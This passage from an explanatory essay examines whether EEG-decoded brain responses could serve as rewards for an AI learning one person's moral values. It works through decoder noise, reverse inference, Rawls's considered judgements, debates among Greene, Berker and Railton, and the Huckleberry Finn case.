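R = r(game) + 3e^(−n/80) × r(brain)

The brain-derived part of the reward has a weight of 3 at the start, 1.1 after 80 games and 0.15 after 240, so wrong readings matter less and less, and in the end only winning counts. A system learning a person's moral values has no separate score like winning. The brain signal alone would define success, so it would have to keep its full weight, errors included.

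The same reservation applies to *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), which trained a program with decoders from 12 people. For nearly all of them, the program learned faster with the brain signal than with a sparse task reward alone, even when the decoder was only moderately accurate. This is good evidence that a weak signal can speed up learning when the goal is already fixed, but it doesn't show whether such a signal could supply the goal.

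Xu and colleagues also argue that brain signals are better than button presses. They asked online workers to label the maze program's moves by pressing keys, and collected 281 responses across three speeds. At the slowest speed, one move every 1.5 seconds, people correctly labelled 74 percent of the right moves but only 53 percent of the wrong ones, even after the researchers excluded anyone who labelled fewer than half the moves. But most of the workers said they would need between 1.5 and 3 seconds or longer per move. The man who reads about a robot's phone call can take as long as he likes, so brain signals largely lose this advantage in his case.

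Researchers have also applied the idea to driving. One group built a wireless EEG recorder that sits in the ear and sends error responses to an AI system, which uses them to correct or reinforce its decisions. They demonstrated it with self-driving vehicles, a maze solver and an assistant. In another study, 20 people sat in a realistic driving simulator while the road situation suddenly changed. A neural network learned to predict the strength of their brain response from the visual scene. The researchers added these predictions to the reward of a driving program, which became better at avoiding collisions.

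The simulator work suggests that once a network can predict people's brain responses, they no longer have to wear electrodes. A moral system could likewise try to predict a person's reactions to stories they have never read. However, nearly everyone reacts to an imminent crash, so the simulator network could learn from the combined recordings of 20 people. Reactions to moral stories would be most useful where people differ, and there the system would need many recordings from the same person.

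### Wrong goal or wrong method

A machine can pursue the wrong goal, or pursue the right one in the wrong way, and a plain error signal doesn't show which has happened. Sang Wan Lee's group at the South Korean university KAIST worked with Microsoft Research Asia to develop a method for telling the two apart. They published it online in August 2026 under the name "Neural Value Alignment", and KAIST announced it that September.

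The announcement gives the example of someone picking up a cup, either to drink from it or to hand it to somebody else. If an AI system misunderstands the person's goal, the person's brain produces a reward prediction error. If the system has the right goal but acts in a way the person did not expect, the brain produces a state prediction error. The researchers recorded EEG while people watched an AI perform tasks. They found a different pattern for each type of error and another when both occurred at once. They then used deep learning to recognise these patterns.

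After a "wrong method" signal, the system keeps its estimate of the goal and changes how it acts, while after a "wrong goal" signal it searches again for what the person wants. In simulations, this method adapted faster than existing approaches when a person's goal suddenly changed or some of the brain feedback was missing. It also did better than versions that used only one of the signals or only the person's behaviour.

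The brain patterns therefore come from real people, but the evidence of faster adaptation comes from simulation. KAIST's announcement describes correcting the AI in real time but gives no decoding accuracy, so it is hard to judge how much of the advantage would remain with a live participant.

The "values" in the name are task goals, such as getting a drink, but the distinction would still be useful to a moral learner. The man with the care robot might object to the phone call because the robot put his safety ahead of his privacy, or only because it should have asked him first. A signal that separated these objections could let the learner use several fewer scenarios. But a robot that brought him tea when he wanted coffee would also have the wrong goal. The method treats this as the same type of error as putting safety ahead of privacy, although it isn't a moral one.

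### The price of noise

The footbridge example shows how much information a noisy decoder loses. A button-press answer to the question about pushing the man gave 0.53 bits of information about whether the participant "counts lives only" or "never kills as a means".

Suppose the system replaces the button with a decoder that is right 66 percent of the time. If the participant counts lives only, he approves of pushing with a probability of 90 percent. The decoder will then read "yes" with a probability of

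0.9 × 0.66 + 0.1 × 0.34 = 0.628

If he never kills as a means, the probability is 0.372. The two hypotheses now make similar predictions, so the question yields only about 0.05 bits of information. A reading of "no" raises the probability of "never kills as a means" from 50 to 63 percent, whereas pressing "no" raised it to 90 percent. The system would need more than 11 such readings to learn as much as it did from one button press.

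The system could also repeat a scenario and go with the majority of the readings. If the errors are independent, the number of repeats needed for the majority to be right 95 percent of the time is roughly

n = 1.645² × p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

where p is the decoder's accuracy and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5 percent in one tail of a bell curve. Because the bottom of the fraction is squared, halving the decoder's margin over chance roughly quadruples the number of repeats.

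| Accuracy of the reading | Information from the pushing question | Repeats for a 95% reliable majority |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (button press) | 0.53 bits | 1 |
| 66% | 0.05 bits | 24 |
| 60% | 0.02 bits | 65 |
| 55% | 0.005 bits | 268 |
| 50% | 0 bits | No number is enough |

If each scenario takes half a minute to read, finding out what a participant thinks of just one takes 12 minutes with 24 repeats and over two hours with 268. A system that stopped as soon as it reached 95 percent confidence would need a little over half as many repeats on average. That would still take much longer than having a willing participant answer by pressing a button.

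A more accurate decoder would need fewer repeats. *Tracing Pilots’ Situation Assessment by Neuroadaptive Cognitive Modeling* reports that decoders typically detect mental states from a single trial with 65 to 95 percent accuracy, provided that the brain patterns are distinct enough and the decoder has enough examples. At 90 percent, three repeats would be enough. But the patterns differ between people and even between sessions, so a system usually has to collect new examples before it can start.

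### Errors that repetition leaves in place

The table's figures depend on the errors in different readings being independent. In practice, an electrode may slip or the participant may get sleepy, causing errors in a whole run of readings. If the errors in any two readings have a correlation of just 0.1, n readings are equivalent to only n/(1 + 0.1(n − 1)) independent ones. So 24 readings are equivalent to about seven independent ones, and no number of readings is equivalent to more than ten.

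Bias is a worse problem, because repetition makes the system more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose the man doesn't object to the robot's phone call but finds stories about robots odd, and the decoder classifies his response to such stories as an objection 60 percent of the time. After 65 repeats, the same calculation as in the table gives a 95 percent chance that most of the readings will show an objection he does not have.

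Xu and colleagues found a small bias of this kind. Their decoder correctly identified 77 percent of the errors in which the program moved to the wrong square, but only 72 percent of those in which it wrongly stayed put. With rewards of +1 and −1, a wrong move would receive an average reward of −0.54, and a wrongful failure to move −0.44. The difference hardly matters in a maze, but a care robot with the same bias would learn to do nothing a little too often, and more readings would not correct this. The system is also supposed to learn from its user whether failing to act is morally as bad as acting wrongly.

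Repeating a scenario may also change the response. If the signal depends on surprise, it should weaken once the participant knows how the story ends, even though his opinion of the ending has not changed. A system that scores a weak response as approval would then wrongly register a change of mind. The same could happen with real actions. If a robot telephones the son every afternoon, the calls will soon stop surprising its user, and the reward would rise as the response weakened, even if the user still resents every call. New versions of the story would keep the surprise, but they would also add new details, so the readings would no longer all be about the same question.

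A sensible precaution is to use the brain signal only where it improves the prediction. *Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) notes that EEG can improve predictions on average while making many individual ones worse. It measures how much including the EEG reduces the prediction error in each case, and checks whether the improvement depends on using that case's own EEG. A system learning moral values could run the same check by pairing each scenario with the man's brain response to a different one. If the predictions stayed just as good, the system would be learning from something other than his reaction to the scenario.

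Some evidence suggests that brain signals can contain information that people's behaviour does not. The programme for *The Fifth Neuroadaptive Technology Conference* (Society for Neuroadaptive Technology, 2026) includes a virtual-reality drone task in which an AI system gave people misleading advice. In a simulation that combined individuals into teams, voting based on behaviour was right 42.6 percent of the time, while a strategy that drew on the neural signals separately was right 68.3 percent of the time. People had apparently registered something that they then overrode on the AI's advice. The researchers could check both the behaviour and the neural signals against a correct answer, but there is no comparable way to tell which to believe when a person's moral answer and brain response disagree.

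### Training a language model on brain recordings

Another approach avoids the live loop by recording people's brain activity once, while they read moral scenarios, and then training a language model on the recordings. Researchers hope the model will then represent moral situations more as people do. Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, using fMRI recordings from a 2013 experiment by Koster-Hale and colleagues. Participants had read about moral, immoral and neutral actions and rated them on a four-point scale.

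Karpov and colleagues used four fairly small language models from the BERT family. They trained some versions to predict activity in 1,024 brain regions, some to classify actions from ETHICS (a standard collection of moral questions), and some to do both. They then tested the models' accuracy on new ETHICS questions. For three of the models, they also calculated a "brain score", the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity in data they had held back.

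The training did not significantly improve the brain score of any model. DeBERTa scored highest, at 0.271 before extra training and 0.273 after training on both kinds of data. RoBERTa's score fell from 0.173 to 0.156. The models predicted activity in regions linked to morality no better than in visual regions, which the researchers included as a control.

The recordings also did not reliably improve moral classification. Average accuracy on the ordinary ETHICS test went from 79.0 percent without the brain data to 80.6 percent with it for RoBERTa, and from 64.1 to 52.9 percent for DeBERTa. Results varied so much between training runs that these differences mean little.

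The experiment doesn't rule out using brain recordings this way. The models were small even for 2024, and Karpov and colleagues think that progress will require more data on moral reasoning. But even if the experiment had succeeded, the models would have learned a shared standard rather than one person's values, because the ETHICS labels were the same for everyone. To learn what the man with the care robot thinks, researchers would need many recordings of him, and his time and patience would limit them just as they limit the live loop.

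### From the grid to everyday use

Zander's university group tested whether the cursor decoder would also work in conversation in *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues, 2026). They first had two men judge cursor jumps as acceptable or unacceptable. The decoder was right 67.4 percent of the time for one man and 64.1 percent for the other, above the chance threshold of 56.2 percent.

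The men then talked with an AI system that presented pictures and completed sentences about them. Some final words fitted well and others badly, as when someone eating soup "could taste the mold". The researchers hoped that a badly fitting word would affect the brain the same way as a cursor jump in the wrong direction. Instead, the decoder's output rose and fell throughout the conversation, with no clear response to the final words. The output also fluctuated between jumps when the researchers ran the decoder continuously on the cursor recordings it had learned from, so they did not analyse the conversation results statistically.

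Timing is part of the problem, because a reward has to belong to a particular event, and the decoder had learned to classify the half-second or so after a jump. Mihić Zidar and colleagues suggest that continuous use would need some other way of finding the relevant moments. An invented scenario can provide such a moment, but a robot moving about a kitchen may do several questionable things at once. The researchers also suspect that an unexpected word and a cursor moving away from its goal may be too different for one decoder to handle. If so, a decoder trained on responses to cursor movements is unlikely to work for moral objections.

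Zander Labs is also working on a larger project, NAFAS (Neuroadaptivity for Autonomous Systems). Germany's federal agency for innovation in cybersecurity is funding it with 30 million euros over four years. In the April 2026 conference programme, Krol writes that the project, which began in late 2023, has completed its first phase. That phase mainly laid the groundwork by collecting data, building decoders that work without lengthy preparation, and developing mobile hardware. The project is also meant to produce working demonstrations, including AI systems that adapt to their users' brain activity.

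Other entries in the programme show how much of this remains to be done. In a virtual-reality game with 19 players, a decoder for yes-or-no decisions was right 66 percent of the time in calibration and 70 percent during play. Another system uses a human observer's brain signals to correct a robot while it works, but the demonstration used a simulated robot and synthetic brain signals. According to a third entry, EEG signals drift over time, so a decoder quickly gets worse unless it keeps adapting. That would be a serious problem for a loop that runs for months. None of the talks or posters is about decoding moral judgement.

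## Whether a neural reaction is evidence of a considered judgement

To learn a participant's considered judgement, a system has to infer a state of mind, such as disapproval, from the brain signal, and then infer the judgement from that state of mind. Either inference can be wrong even if the system detects the signal perfectly.

### From the signal to disapproval

Suppose a participant disapproves of what he reads in 20 percent of trials, and a certain brain signal appears in 80 percent of those trials and 40 percent of the others. In 100 trials, the signal will appear in 16 of the 20 in which he disapproves and in 32 of the other 80. A system that recorded an objection whenever the signal appeared would therefore be wrong in 32 of 48 cases, or two-thirds of the time.

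The mistake is to treat the probability of the signal given disapproval (80 percent) as the probability of disapproval given the signal (33 percent). Most brain-imaging experiments start with a mental process and look for the activity that accompanies it. Reverse inference means concluding from the activity that the process took place. *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) used Bayes' rule to measure how strongly the activity supports that conclusion.

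Researchers commonly assume that activity in Broca's area, at the front left of the brain, indicates language processing. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, the area was active in 19 percent of those that involved language and 8 percent of those that did not. If we start out 50 percent confident that someone is processing language, activity there should therefore raise our confidence to 69 percent. This multiplies the odds by 2.3, a number called the Bayes factor. By a common convention, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence and one above 10 is strong.

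The signal in the invented example appears in 80 percent of disapproving trials and 40 percent of the others, so its Bayes factor is 2. Raising the probability of disapproval from 20 to 90 percent would require a factor of 36. If the signal still appeared in 80 percent of disapproving trials, it would reach that factor only by appearing in about 2 percent of the others.

Poldrack notes that researchers can also strengthen a reverse inference by choosing a task that already makes the mental process likely. This is little help to a system meant to learn something new. If a story is so outrageous that the participant has an 80 percent chance of disapproving before the signal is measured, the signal raises that chance to 89 percent, but most of the confidence comes from the story. The loop needs less predictable scenarios, where the system has to rely on the signal.

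Poldrack adds that inferences from behaviour have the same limitation. Pressing a button marked "wrong" is also only evidence of disapproval, but usually much better evidence. If a participant presses it in 95 percent of the cases in which he disapproves and by mistake in 5 percent of the others, a press raises a 20 percent probability of disapproval to 83 percent. The participant also knows what the button means and can correct a slip, whereas he may not know that his brain has produced a signal.

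### Surprise, disgust and attention

The 40 percent in the example depends on which other scenarios the participant sees. Suppose half of them are dull and produce the signal 10 percent of the time, while the other half are vivid and produce it 70 percent of the time. If researchers test the decoder on only disapproved and dull scenarios, with disapproval still at 20 percent, two out of three signals will come from disapproved scenarios. If the system then replaces the dull scenarios with vivid ones, that share will fall to 22 percent, barely above the 20 percent rate of disapproval.

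Surprise, disgust or attention could account for the extra signals. A stranger giving his house to a poor family is surprising but hardly wrong. A description of a nurse cleaning an infected wound may disgust a participant who admires her. A story set in the participant's own street may hold his attention whatever happens in it. A good test of a moral decoder would include many stories like these and report how often each kind produced a false alarm.

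Noticing the morally important part of a story is different from reaching a judgement about it. In *Attunement and Reason*, Wu argues that much of what philosophers describe as moral perception is better understood as moral attention. The man with the care robot might immediately notice that the woman in the story had not agreed to the phone call, and still conclude that the robot was right to make it. A neural signal that he had noticed would be evidence of moral sensitivity, but the system would wrongly treat it as an objection.

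Machine-learning decoders use patterns across many measurements, which can be more specific than activity in a single region. However, Weiskopf (2021), in *What Decoding Can't Do*, explains that a classifier contains no information about what causes what. It can accurately identify which task a person is doing without showing what the brain activity contributes to it. A decoder might separate approved from rejected stories because the rejected ones were more surprising, and its accuracy would not distinguish this from detecting a moral judgement.

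Researchers have misread brain imaging in this way before. *When fixing problems kills personal development* gives the example of the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the middle of the brain. Many researchers took activity there as a sign of mental conflict, until others showed that physical or mental effort could produce it without any conflict. The paper also warns against dismissing every reverse inference, that is, every inference from brain activity to a mental state. Some signals are specific enough to be useful, but researchers have to demonstrate this for each signal and setting.

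Research on moral judgement has the same problem. In 2001, the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues used fMRI to compare "personal" moral dilemmas, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley, with "impersonal" ones, such as diverting the trolley. Several regions associated with emotion were more active during the personal dilemmas. According to *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, researchers now discuss those regions as part of a network active in many situations, and one later study linked its activity to how much detail people were keeping in mind, not to how emotional the experience was. The 2001 study also compared kinds of scenario, so it did not show that approving and disapproving of the same act involved different brain regions, which the learning loop would need.

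Poldrack says that behaviour strengthened the inference in the same experiment, because participants took longer to call a personal harm "appropriate" than "inappropriate", as if they had to overcome an emotional response. But *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (Berker, 2009) explains that the average time for "inappropriate" included stories nearly everyone rejected at once, such as one about a husband who hires someone to rape his wife so that she will appreciate him comforting her. When Greene's group left such stories out, they found no reliable difference in response times, so these no longer support the inference.

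### What makes a judgement considered

Even if a decoder could reliably identify disapproval, the system would still need to know whether the participant stood by it. The idea of a considered judgement comes mainly from the political philosopher John Rawls. In "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" (1951), he required that the person judging have nothing to gain or lose from the verdict, look carefully into the facts and feel certain of the answer, and that the judgement be stable. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he described considered judgements as those most likely to show our moral capacities without distortion, and excluded judgements made hesitantly or when upset or frightened.

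In 1951, Rawls excluded judgements about hypothetical cases from considered judgements, which would rule out responses to every invented scenario, although many later philosophers have relied on such cases. He also required the judgement to be intuitive, meaning that the person did not reach it by consciously applying an ethical principle. A person could reach an intuitive judgement in this sense after a long inquiry into the facts, so it need not be impulsive.

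Considered judgements are only the starting point of Rawls's method. A person looks for principles that would explain them, and where a judgement and a principle conflict, revises whichever seems less convincing. When the judgements and principles fit together, the person has reached what Rawls called reflective equilibrium. In the wide version of the method, the person also considers rival principles and the arguments for them. The result is always provisional, because a new case or argument can upset it.

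The man with the care robot might first judge that the robot was wrong to telephone the woman's son. He explains this with the principle that nobody should pass on information about a person without asking them. Then he remembers that he was grateful when a neighbour called an ambulance for him after a fall, so he adds an exception for emergencies. He then has to decide whether an hour without moving counts as an emergency. He may conclude that the robot should have spoken to the woman first and telephoned only if she did not answer.

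A brain response to the original story might reflect the judgement he started with, which is only the first step, but it could not show whether that judgement would survive the comparison with the ambulance. A fast response can still belong to a considered judgement. If he worked out his view years ago, his brain may respond within half a second to a story that goes against it. But a passing irritation might produce a similar response. Telling the two apart requires knowing what he thought before and what he would say afterwards, which a one-second recording does not capture.

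The conditions that make a brain response easier to record may also make the judgement less considered. Gherman and Zander used news clips to trigger stronger moral reactions. Participants' average ratings of feeling distressed rose from 1.66 before the task to 2.33 afterwards, and their ratings of feeling upset rose from 1.42 to 2.08, although neither increase quite reached statistical significance. Upsetting people is a sensible way to look for a weak signal, but Rawls would have set aside judgements made in that state.

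### Whether quick reactions are where judgement happens

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt would object that this picture gives reasoning too large a role. In "The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail" (2001), he argued that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions, and that people reason mostly afterwards, to justify their verdicts to others. Minozzi and Neblo (2015) call the underlying idea affective primacy, meaning that emotional processing dominates rational processing in the great majority of situations.

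In Haidt's best-known example, Mark and Julie, an adult brother and sister, decide to have sex once, use several forms of birth control, and feel closer afterwards. Greene (2017) writes in *The rat-a-gorical imperative* that people typically condemn the couple strongly, and continue to do so even when they struggle to give a coherent reason. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding.

In Haidt's account, an intuition produces the explicit verdict, and the reasons come later. Someone who feels that Mark and Julie did wrong will press "wrong", which records the verdict without the justification that Haidt distrusts. A brain recording might seem better because it is closer to the intuition, but it would add information only when the reaction and the explicit answer differed.

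People also use the word "intuition" for different things. Lenman (2015), in *Scepticism about Intuition*, remarks on how slippery such talk can be. Berker notes that many psychologists use the word for any spontaneous gut feeling, which has little to do with what philosophers mean by it. Meylan, in *Rationalité et affectivité des intuitions*, argues that intuitions are affective states close to emotions, not beliefs, but that they can still be rational or irrational. On her view, a decoder that detected a person's feeling might in principle detect an intuition, but the system would still have to find out whether the intuition was rational.

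### Greene and Singer against some intuitions

Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer have argued that some moral intuitions deserve less trust than others, and that neuroscience helps show which. According to Greene's dual-process theory, emotional processes drive characteristically deontological judgements, such as refusing to push the man off the footbridge. Slower, more deliberate processes drive characteristically consequentialist ones, such as approving of diverting the trolley to save more people. The two kinds of process compete to determine the verdict.

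Greene and Singer conclude that people should discount the deontological intuitions. Singer also uses this conclusion to argue against reflective equilibrium, because a method that fits principles to untrustworthy intuitions would produce untrustworthy principles. If they are right, a system that rewarded itself for avoiding strong emotional reactions would be learning from the responses it should discount.

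Berker accepts that something like the dual-process theory may be true, but denies that it discredits deontological intuitions. He first rejects three arguments. The first is that emotion drives these intuitions and is therefore a bad guide, but this gives no reason to think that emotion is unreliable in morality. The second is that emotional processes rely on crude shortcuts. Researchers can show that a shortcut fails in arithmetic or probability because they know the correct answer, but in ethics the correct answer is in dispute. The third is that evolution shaped these emotional reactions for life in small groups, but evolution presumably also shaped the capacities behind consequentialist judgements and mathematics.

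Greene and Singer have a better argument, which Berker reconstructs as follows. Deontological intuitions respond to whether a harm is "up close and personal". It makes no moral difference whether someone kills with his hands or from a distance, so these intuitions should carry no weight.

Berker doubts that the intuitions respond to how personal the harm is. In an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm, a trolley is heading for five people on a giant revolving tray. Pushing the tray moves them to safety but sends it into a bystander, who dies. Kamm judges this permissible, although the harm is as personal as pushing the man off the footbridge. Berker also points out that a deontologist can make the opposite complaint, that consequentialist intuitions ignore relevant features, such as that one person's gain does not make up for another's loss.

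His main objection is that the brain scans contribute nothing to the better argument, which is just as convincing without the word "emotional". That argument rests entirely on a claim about which features trigger the intuition and a moral judgement about whether those features matter, and a scan can't settle the moral judgement. Anyone who keeps the neuroscience in the argument has to fall back on one of the bad arguments.

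Greene replied in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker* (2010) and returned to the subject in a 2014 article in *Ethics*. Königs (2018) reports that Greene has modified his argument for utilitarianism several times since Berker's criticism, and has made a considerable effort to show why his findings matter for ethics.

Berker's objection implies that a designer can neither discount the man's reaction to the phone call just because it involved an emotional region of the brain nor trust it just because it was fast and involuntary. Someone has to find out what he was reacting to and whether that matters. He might dismiss his reaction as silly if it was to the robot's cheerful tone of voice, but stand by it if it was to the lack of consent. He is the obvious person to ask, since the loop is meant to learn his values, though his considered answer may not be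 morally correct.

### Intuition as a learned skill

The philosopher Peter Railton views quick reactions much more favourably. In *The affective dog and its rational tale* (2014), he draws on neuroscience that treats emotion as a flexible learning system that continually updates its estimates of how good or bad things are. On this view, an intuition can reflect years of experience that the person could not put into words.

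Greene retells Railton's main example, an invented story about a defence lawyer in a murder trial. She has presented overwhelming evidence but senses that the jury is unconvinced. She increasingly feels that she should drop her usual detached style and speak from the heart, and she wins the case. She spends some time weighing this feeling against her own reasoning rather than simply obeying it. The feeling is neither a reflex nor a conclusion from the facts she can observe.

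Railton also thinks that people's condemnation of Mark and Julie may be wiser than it looks. In the story everything turned out well, but the couple could not have known that it would, and they risked serious damage to their relationship. People may be responding to that danger even if they cannot easily name it.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to risks that a scenario rules out. Berker describes a 2009 study in which Greene's group asked about variants of the footbridge case. Participants who did not accept that pushing the man was certain to save the five were more likely to call the push unacceptable. The earlier example of a participant who doubts that a body can stop a trolley is therefore realistic.

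In his reply to Railton, Greene agrees that intuitions can be smart, but only if the person has learned from cases similar to the one at hand and from feedback that matched the values that matter. A person who learned to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but not on the ice in Manitoba. Greene thinks unusual hypothetical cases often fail the first requirement, because the acts in them don't have their usual consequences. Pushing people off bridges nearly always ends badly, so a reaction against it may suit ordinary cases but not a story where it saves five lives.

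This is a serious problem for scenarios about care robots. A retired nurse has probably learned a lot from experience about when a silent patient needs help, so her unease at a story about neglect deserves attention. But few people in their eighties have lived with a robot that makes phone calls. Their reactions to one may come from films, frustration with telephone menus or experience with intrusive relatives, and only the last seems clearly relevant.

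*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* makes a related criticism of Railton. Even if moral intuitions come from sophisticated learning, philosophers who appeal to them must still give reasons to trust the particular intuitions they use. A designer who wants to use an intuition as a reward must do the same.

Greene also separates having an intuition from relying on it. A person can override the horror of imagining pushing the man but cannot make it disappear. Greene cites his 2014 fMRI study with Amitai Shenhav, which linked the immediate emotional response ("How bad do I feel about pushing?") and the overall assessment ("Does saving four extra lives justify doing this terrible thing?") to different brain regions. Two people might therefore feel the same horror and reach opposite verdicts, and a decoder that picked up the horror would give both the same score.

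### The order of the questions

The case against quick reactions would be stronger if careful reflection reliably removed their faults. In a 2012 study, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this on people who reflect on moral cases professionally. They had philosophers, other academics and non-academics judge pairs of scenarios in different orders. The pairs included trolley-like cases and cases about the difference between acting and failing to act. The order affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's, and it also affected which general moral principles the philosophers went on to endorse.

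In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to reduce the effect by making some participants wait before answering and encouraging them to consider other versions of the scenario and other ways of describing it. This did not help. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue, or who reported having had a stable opinion before the experiment.

These results make it harder to say when a judgement counts as considered. A philosopher who knows the trolley problem, feels certain and has just spent time thinking about it seems to meet most of Rawls's conditions, yet might have answered differently if the scenarios had come in another order. The studies suggest that one careful answer in one session is not enough to establish that a judgement is considered. They do not show that reflection is useless, because a short delay in an online experiment is very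 different from the long process of comparing cases and principles that Rawls had in mind.

A learning loop would add to the problem because it chooses each scenario based on earlier responses. Two people with the same values might give different first answers by chance, then see different scenarios, and end up with different value models partly because of the order. A designer could check for this by presenting some pairs of scenarios in one order and, several weeks later, in the other. Replacing the answers with brain responses would not obviously help. If seeing the footbridge scenario first makes diverting a trolley feel worse, the brain's response to the trolley scenario might change too.

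### Huckleberry Finn

Implicit responses are useful because people do not always say what they think, especially to someone whose opinion matters to them. The man might press "acceptable" after the story about the phone call because he does not want to seem ungrateful to his son, who paid for the robot. His neural reaction might be free of such politeness, since he does not produce it to communicate anything. This advantage would be smaller if he answered in private, and might shrink further once he knew what the electrodes were for.

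A deeper argument for implicit responses is that people can be sincere but mistaken about their own values. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up believing it is theft to help a slave escape, and his conscience troubles him so much that he sets off to turn Jim in. When he meets two men hunting for runaways, he finds he cannot do it and lies to protect his friend. Afterwards he blames himself for being too weak to do what he still believes is right.

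Jonathan Bennett made Huck's case famous in "The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn" (1974), describing it as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, which sympathy wins. Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), goes further and gives Huck moral credit for what he does. Through their conversations on the river, Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself, though he never puts this into words. In her view, he is responding to what makes it wrong to betray Jim.

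If a system had asked Huck Finn whether it was right to help a slave escape, he would have sincerely answered "wrong". His neural reaction to the thought of betraying Jim might have been a better guide to what he cared about, and perhaps to what he would have concluded under better conditions for judging. Rawls's method allows for this, because Huck might have given up his principle about property if he had compared it with his conviction that he could not betray Jim.

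But feelings can also be worse than principles. Bennett gives the example of a sick child who clings to his mother and screams when she tries to hand him to the doctor. Out of sympathy she wants to keep hold of him, but she is right to hand him over. A man who sincerely believes in equality might feel uneasy when a nurse of another race enters his room, and would be ashamed of the feeling. A decoder might detect a conflict between reaction and principle in his case as in Huck's, but it would not show which was right. Readers know that Huck's feelings are right because they already know that slavery is wrong.

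### A decoder trained on answers

A brain response can correct a person's explicit answer only if the decoder is reliable when the two disagree. The usual way of training and testing decoders cannot show that it is.

A decoder trained on the participant's own answers learns to reproduce those answers. Trained on Huck's, it would learn to classify his reaction to helping Jim as disapproval and his reaction to betraying Jim as approval. The test would count any difference between its output and his answers as the decoder's error.

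Gherman and Zander removed the statements that participants had not answered as expected, including those marked "uncertain", from both the training and the test data. Some of the "uncertain" trials were probably noise, because the researchers had told participants to press "uncertain" if they did not know a word or had stopped paying attention. Removing such trials makes sense if the aim is to get clean examples of agreement and disagreement.

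The researchers knew only that the answers on the removed trials differed from what they expected, so the participant's reaction may still have matched the answer on those trials. But a participant with strong egalitarian views who hesitated over a particular statement may have been more conflicted than usual, and the decoder's data did not include those responses. Because the answer matched the label on every remaining trial, even perfect accuracy on those trials would have shown nothing about cases like Huck's.

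Gherman and Zander chose this procedure to be sure how participants had understood each statement. They also note that implicit and explicit moral reasoning may involve different brain activity, and they recommend experiments without explicit answers. Such experiments would avoid the influence of the button but leave the researchers with no answers to use as labels.

A disagreement between the decoder and the man's answer would be hard to interpret even with a far better decoder than any that exists. Suppose a decoder matches people's answers 90 percent of the time, and the man has a hidden objection in 5 percent of the cases in which he presses "acceptable". Suppose also that the decoder is just as accurate for hidden objections, which nobody has shown. Of 1,000 "acceptable" answers, 50 would conceal an objection, and the decoder would detect 45 of them. It would also report an objection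 in 95 of the other 950. Only 45 of its 140 reports, or 32 percent, would be correct, so letting the decoder overrule the man would usually replace a true answer with a false one.

Researchers could test whether the decoder's output deserves any weight by checking whether it adds information that was in neither the button presses nor the training labels. They might take the scenarios on which the decoder and the participant disagreed, mix them with some on which they agreed, and discuss them all with the participant a few weeks later. The interviewer should not know which were which. If participants changed their minds much more often where the decoder had disagreed with them, and moved towards its reading, the brain response would have revealed something that their original answers had missed.

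For a fair comparison, each scenario in the first set should have a counterpart that the participant found equally difficult, because people often change their answers to close cases. Otherwise the decoder might appear to provide insight only because it makes more errors on scenarios about which the participant has mixed feelings. The researchers could also compare the decoder's output with anonymous answers, or with what participants did when they faced a similar choice in real life. None of the decoding experiments on moral agreement has included such a test.

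### A reason to ask again

The system could use a brain response only as a reason to ask the participant to reconsider a scenario. Only the participant's answer after reflection would then change the value model. Poldrack (2008) recommends a similar role for reverse inference in general, which he thinks will be most useful for driving further experiments.

Berker gives neuroscience a similar role in ethics, comparing it to a friend who suggests a theorem to someone stuck on a mathematical proof. The suggestion may be very helpful, but the proof's validity does not depend on the friend. A brain response might likewise lead the man to notice that the robot's phone call bothers him more than he had admitted. He would then have to work out why, and whether he agreed with that reaction on reflection.

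The hypothetical decoder that was right in only 32 percent of its disagreements would be quite good at choosing which questions to repeat. The system would otherwise have to repeat all 1,000 questions to find the 50 hidden objections, but with the decoder it could repeat 140 and find 45 of them, if the man recognised the objections on a second look. A false alarm would take a few seconds of his time instead of putting a false value into the model.

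A decoder with 55 percent accuracy would be almost useless even for this purpose. It would flag 455 of the 1,000 answers, of which only about 27 or 28 would conceal an objection. That is 6 percent of the flagged answers, compared with 5 percent if the system picked answers at random. Flagging answers therefore requires less accuracy than using the response as a reward, but still more than anyone has demonstrated for moral agreement.

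The wording and timing of the second question would also matter. If the system told the man that it had detected an objection in his brain activity, he might invent an objection to match. It would be better to show him the scenario again without comment and ask what he thinks and why. The system should also repeat some scenarios at random, so that he cannot treat every repetition as a hint that his first answer was wrong.

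Some reactions will remain after he has thought them through, like the horror at pushing someone off a footbridge. He might decide that he wants the robot to phone his son in an emergency and still feel resentment each time he reads about it. Once he has confirmed his answer on a couple of different days, the system should stop asking, even if the neural signal keeps appearing.

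## Whether moral values can be learned from reactions to scenarios

Even if the system read every response perfectly, and the man stood by all his answers on reflection, its designers could make very different claims about the finished value model. They might claim only that it predicts his verdicts, including on scenarios he has never seen. They might claim that it contains the values behind those verdicts, the things he cares about that lead him to give them. Or they might claim that it has learned what is right.

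Researchers often leave it unclear which of these they mean. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions of value alignment were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and found that these papers focus mainly on whether a model matches human judgements about carefully chosen scenarios. Such a match supports the claim about predicting verdicts, but the other two claims need further argument.

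### Predicting verdicts without a brain signal

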